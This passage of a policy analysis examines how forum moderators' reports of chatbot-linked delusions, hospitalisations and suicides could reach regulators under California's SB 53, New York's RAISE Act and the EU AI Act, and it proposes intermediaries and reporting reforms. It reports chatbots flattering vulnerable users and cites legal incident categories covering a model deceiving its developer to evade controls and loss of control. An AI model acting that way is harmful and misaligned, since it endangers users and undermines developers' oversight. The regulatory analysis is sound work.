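| EU AI Act, article 73 (incidents) | No, the company reports | Only if the chatbot is a "high-risk" system |
| EU AI Act, article 85 (complaints) | Yes | Only if they point to a breach of the Act |

California's law applies to the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Four kinds of event count:

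- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

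A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Six hospital cases are too few to meet the first condition, and even 600 would not meet the second, because encouraging a delusion is none of these things.

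A suicide comes closer to qualifying, since a loss of control counts even if only one person dies. But the law does not define "loss of control", and a chatbot that flatters a suicidal user may be doing what its training rewarded. A bereaved family could file a report arguing that the death qualifies, but the office only "may review" reports from the public, while it must review those from developers. Its annual summary will cover only the incidents it has reviewed, so a moderator's report that nobody opened would not be counted.

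The public can already submit reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Outsiders can't obtain these reports through a public records request. Cal OES can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no earlier one, so there is no official account yet of what people have reported.

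New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final amendments, uses California's definition of an incident and also lets the state ignore reports from the public. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

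New York's version is easier to expand. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish its first annual report in 2028. The office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models, so the report could describe a pattern of psychological harm that falls outside the definition. The office can also introduce further reporting requirements for developers.

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of harm but applies it to different products. Article 72 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release, using data from the organisations that deploy them or from other sources, which could include forums. Under article 73, these companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Serious harm to a person's health qualifies, even if the system caused it indirectly,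 so a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital may well qualify. However, the high-risk category mostly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and does not normally include general chatbots.

On a plain reading, the European Union's duty to report AI incidents is already in force but covers no systems until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the duties to monitor systems and report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended *Article 113* applies those rules from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

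The moderator could instead complain under article 85, which is open to anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act. The EU's AI Office is responsible for chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and the Omnibus allows it to investigate after such a complaint. But the moderator would have to identify a breach. The closest is probably a breach of article 5, which bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it would be hard to show that ordinary flattery meets that test. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must answer within four months, but the Omnibus sets no such deadline for replying to the moderator.

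Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Many of them have signed the EU's code of practice, agreeing to look for incidents in sources such as social media posts. Serious harm to mental health can count as an incident. Of the EU's rules, this reporting duty best fits the six hospital cases. A moderator can't use it directly, but could send the developer evidence that triggers it.

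California's advisers, Bommasani and colleagues, had imagined something broader than SB 53, and noted that existing regulators could address some of the reported harms without new powers. The Federal Trade Commission is still the more promising place for an American moderator to write. It accepts complaints about any product, and has already received some that link chatbots to delusions.

### Why forums make poor trusted flaggers

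The EU already gives some outside groups priority when they report problems online. Under article 22 of its Digital Services Act, a national regulator can recognise an organisation as a trusted flagger if it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and works accurately and objectively. Platforms must deal with its notices first and without undue delay, but they still decide whether to remove the content. The organisation must publish a yearly report on its notices, and can lose its status if too many of them are inaccurate.

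A volunteer forum would struggle to qualify as a trusted flagger. It is usually not an organisation with an address in an EU country, and a subreddit's moderators are not independent of platforms, because they depend on Reddit. Few moderation teams could spare the time to write the required yearly report. The bigger obstacle is that trusted flaggers report illegal content that a platform hosts for its users. A chatbot's private reply telling a man he is a prophet is usually legal, and no platform has shown it to the public.

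The Human Line Project comes closer to qualifying under article 22 because it is an organisation with a clear area of expertise, but it would still need a scheme designed for harmful behaviour by AI systems. Such a scheme could keep the useful part of article 22, under which groups earn faster treatment through accurate reports and lose it through careless ones. Regulators should also consider reports from groups that haven't earned faster treatment, because otherwise small and badly organised communities would wait the longest to have harms heard.

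### Databases built from the news

Existing databases of AI incidents draw mostly on journalism, so regulators may not find community reports there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news headlines about AI from around the world. Dai and colleagues found that the public's submissions to the AI Incident Database are also typically news events. One of their examples is the New Orleans police's use of banned facial-recognition software. That entry covers what the police did with the software and gives little information about how the software itself behaves.

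A database of this kind can't record a harm until a journalist has written about it. A regulator that waited for the *Rolling Stone* article on chatbot delusions would have been about a month behind the surge of posts on Reddit. Other harms never become news. A man who sleeps badly and loses his job after months of chatbot use is an unlikely subject for an article, especially if he lives in a country with few technology reporters. One article may also describe dozens of people. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many people have suffered a harm, and a regulator that ranked dangers by it would partly be ranking them by how newsworthy they are.

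News coverage has the advantage that reporters often check what they are told. The New York Times and Bloomberg investigated cases that a forum could only have repeated. The databases are therefore more useful for confirming and documenting a harm than for giving the first warning.

### Options for regulators, from informal to formal

Regulators' simplest option is to read public forums, which requires no new law. It is also cheap, as Rowe and colleagues' study of Reddit showed. But people may stop confiding in a forum if they know that officials are reading it, and someone who already believes the government is watching him would feel vindicated. An agency can reduce this risk by announcing which forums it monitors, storing totals instead of names, and staying out of support groups. It should use what it learns only to decide what to ask developers, because the posts alone would not justify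 a penalty.

A public reporting form would let people choose whether to tell the regulator about a harm. California already has one, so legislators would mainly need to widen the definition of an incident to include, for example, a suicide attempt or hospital stay linked to a chatbot. However, the flood of reports that Bommasani and colleagues warned about could mean that submissions go unread.

The agency would need to read only the most serious reports and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each month and 300 mention a death or a hospital stay. Reading those 300 and a random 200 of the others, at 15 minutes each, would take 125 hours, less than one full-time job. Software could group the remaining reports by product, date and type of harm. The law should require this minimum, instead of using California's wording, "may review", and should make the agency publish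 how many reports it left unread.

An intermediary could also pool reports from many communities. Moderators could send it their anonymous monthly tallies, and it would combine them, ask developers how many people had used each model, and alert regulators to unusual patterns. FLARE-AI could deliver the reports. This would be a form of aggregated individual reporting in which communities help collect the reports.

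Since the 1970s, American pilots who make a mistake have been able to report it to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, which could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A similar intermediary would suit people who are willing to describe a breakdown but don't want a regulator or an AI company to know their names.

Intermediaries can run out of money, as many outside reporting projects have, and one that relied on donations from AI companies would have a reason to be gentle with them. The New York State Senate made large developers share the running costs of the state's new office, in amounts the state sets. A similar levy could fund an intermediary without giving any company a say in what the intermediary publishes. Moderators should still be free to contact a regulator directly, in case the intermediary ignores them.

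Regulators could also protect people who report. The whistleblower section of SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that even the outside companies that test models get no protection from retaliation. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

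Moderators are volunteers, so they would need protection from forms of retaliation other than dismissal. A developer could close a moderator's account or threaten to sue, and Reddit could remove the moderator from the forum. Anonymity would help, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared allow it.

Critics could reasonably fear that protection would shelter false accusations, including some from people paid by a rival company. SB 53 addresses this for employees by requiring them to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real. Legislators could apply the same test to moderators and protect only reports to a regulator or the intermediary. Anyone who knowingly made a false report would lose the protection. Protected status should not carry a duty to report, because that would be unfair to volunteers.

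The most formal option is to require developers to respond to community reports. SB 53 comes close to this. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact it, but doesn't have to reply. A large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation and actions to any employee who manages these risks and raises a serious concern through its internal process, but a moderator who reports six hospital cases has no right to such updates.

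Developers could easily meet a duty to answer with nothing but form letters. OpenAI did reply to Brooks, but its replies were useless. Answering every complaint would be a huge task for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the duty should apply to patterns that the regulator or intermediary has forwarded. The law should require the developer to state whether it searched its logs, how often it found the fault before and after the update, and what it changed. A developer that found nothing would have to describe its search in enough detail for an auditor to repeat it. The consumer bureau's limits of 15 days for a first response and 60 for a full one would be a sensible starting point, with a shorter limit where people might die in the meantime.
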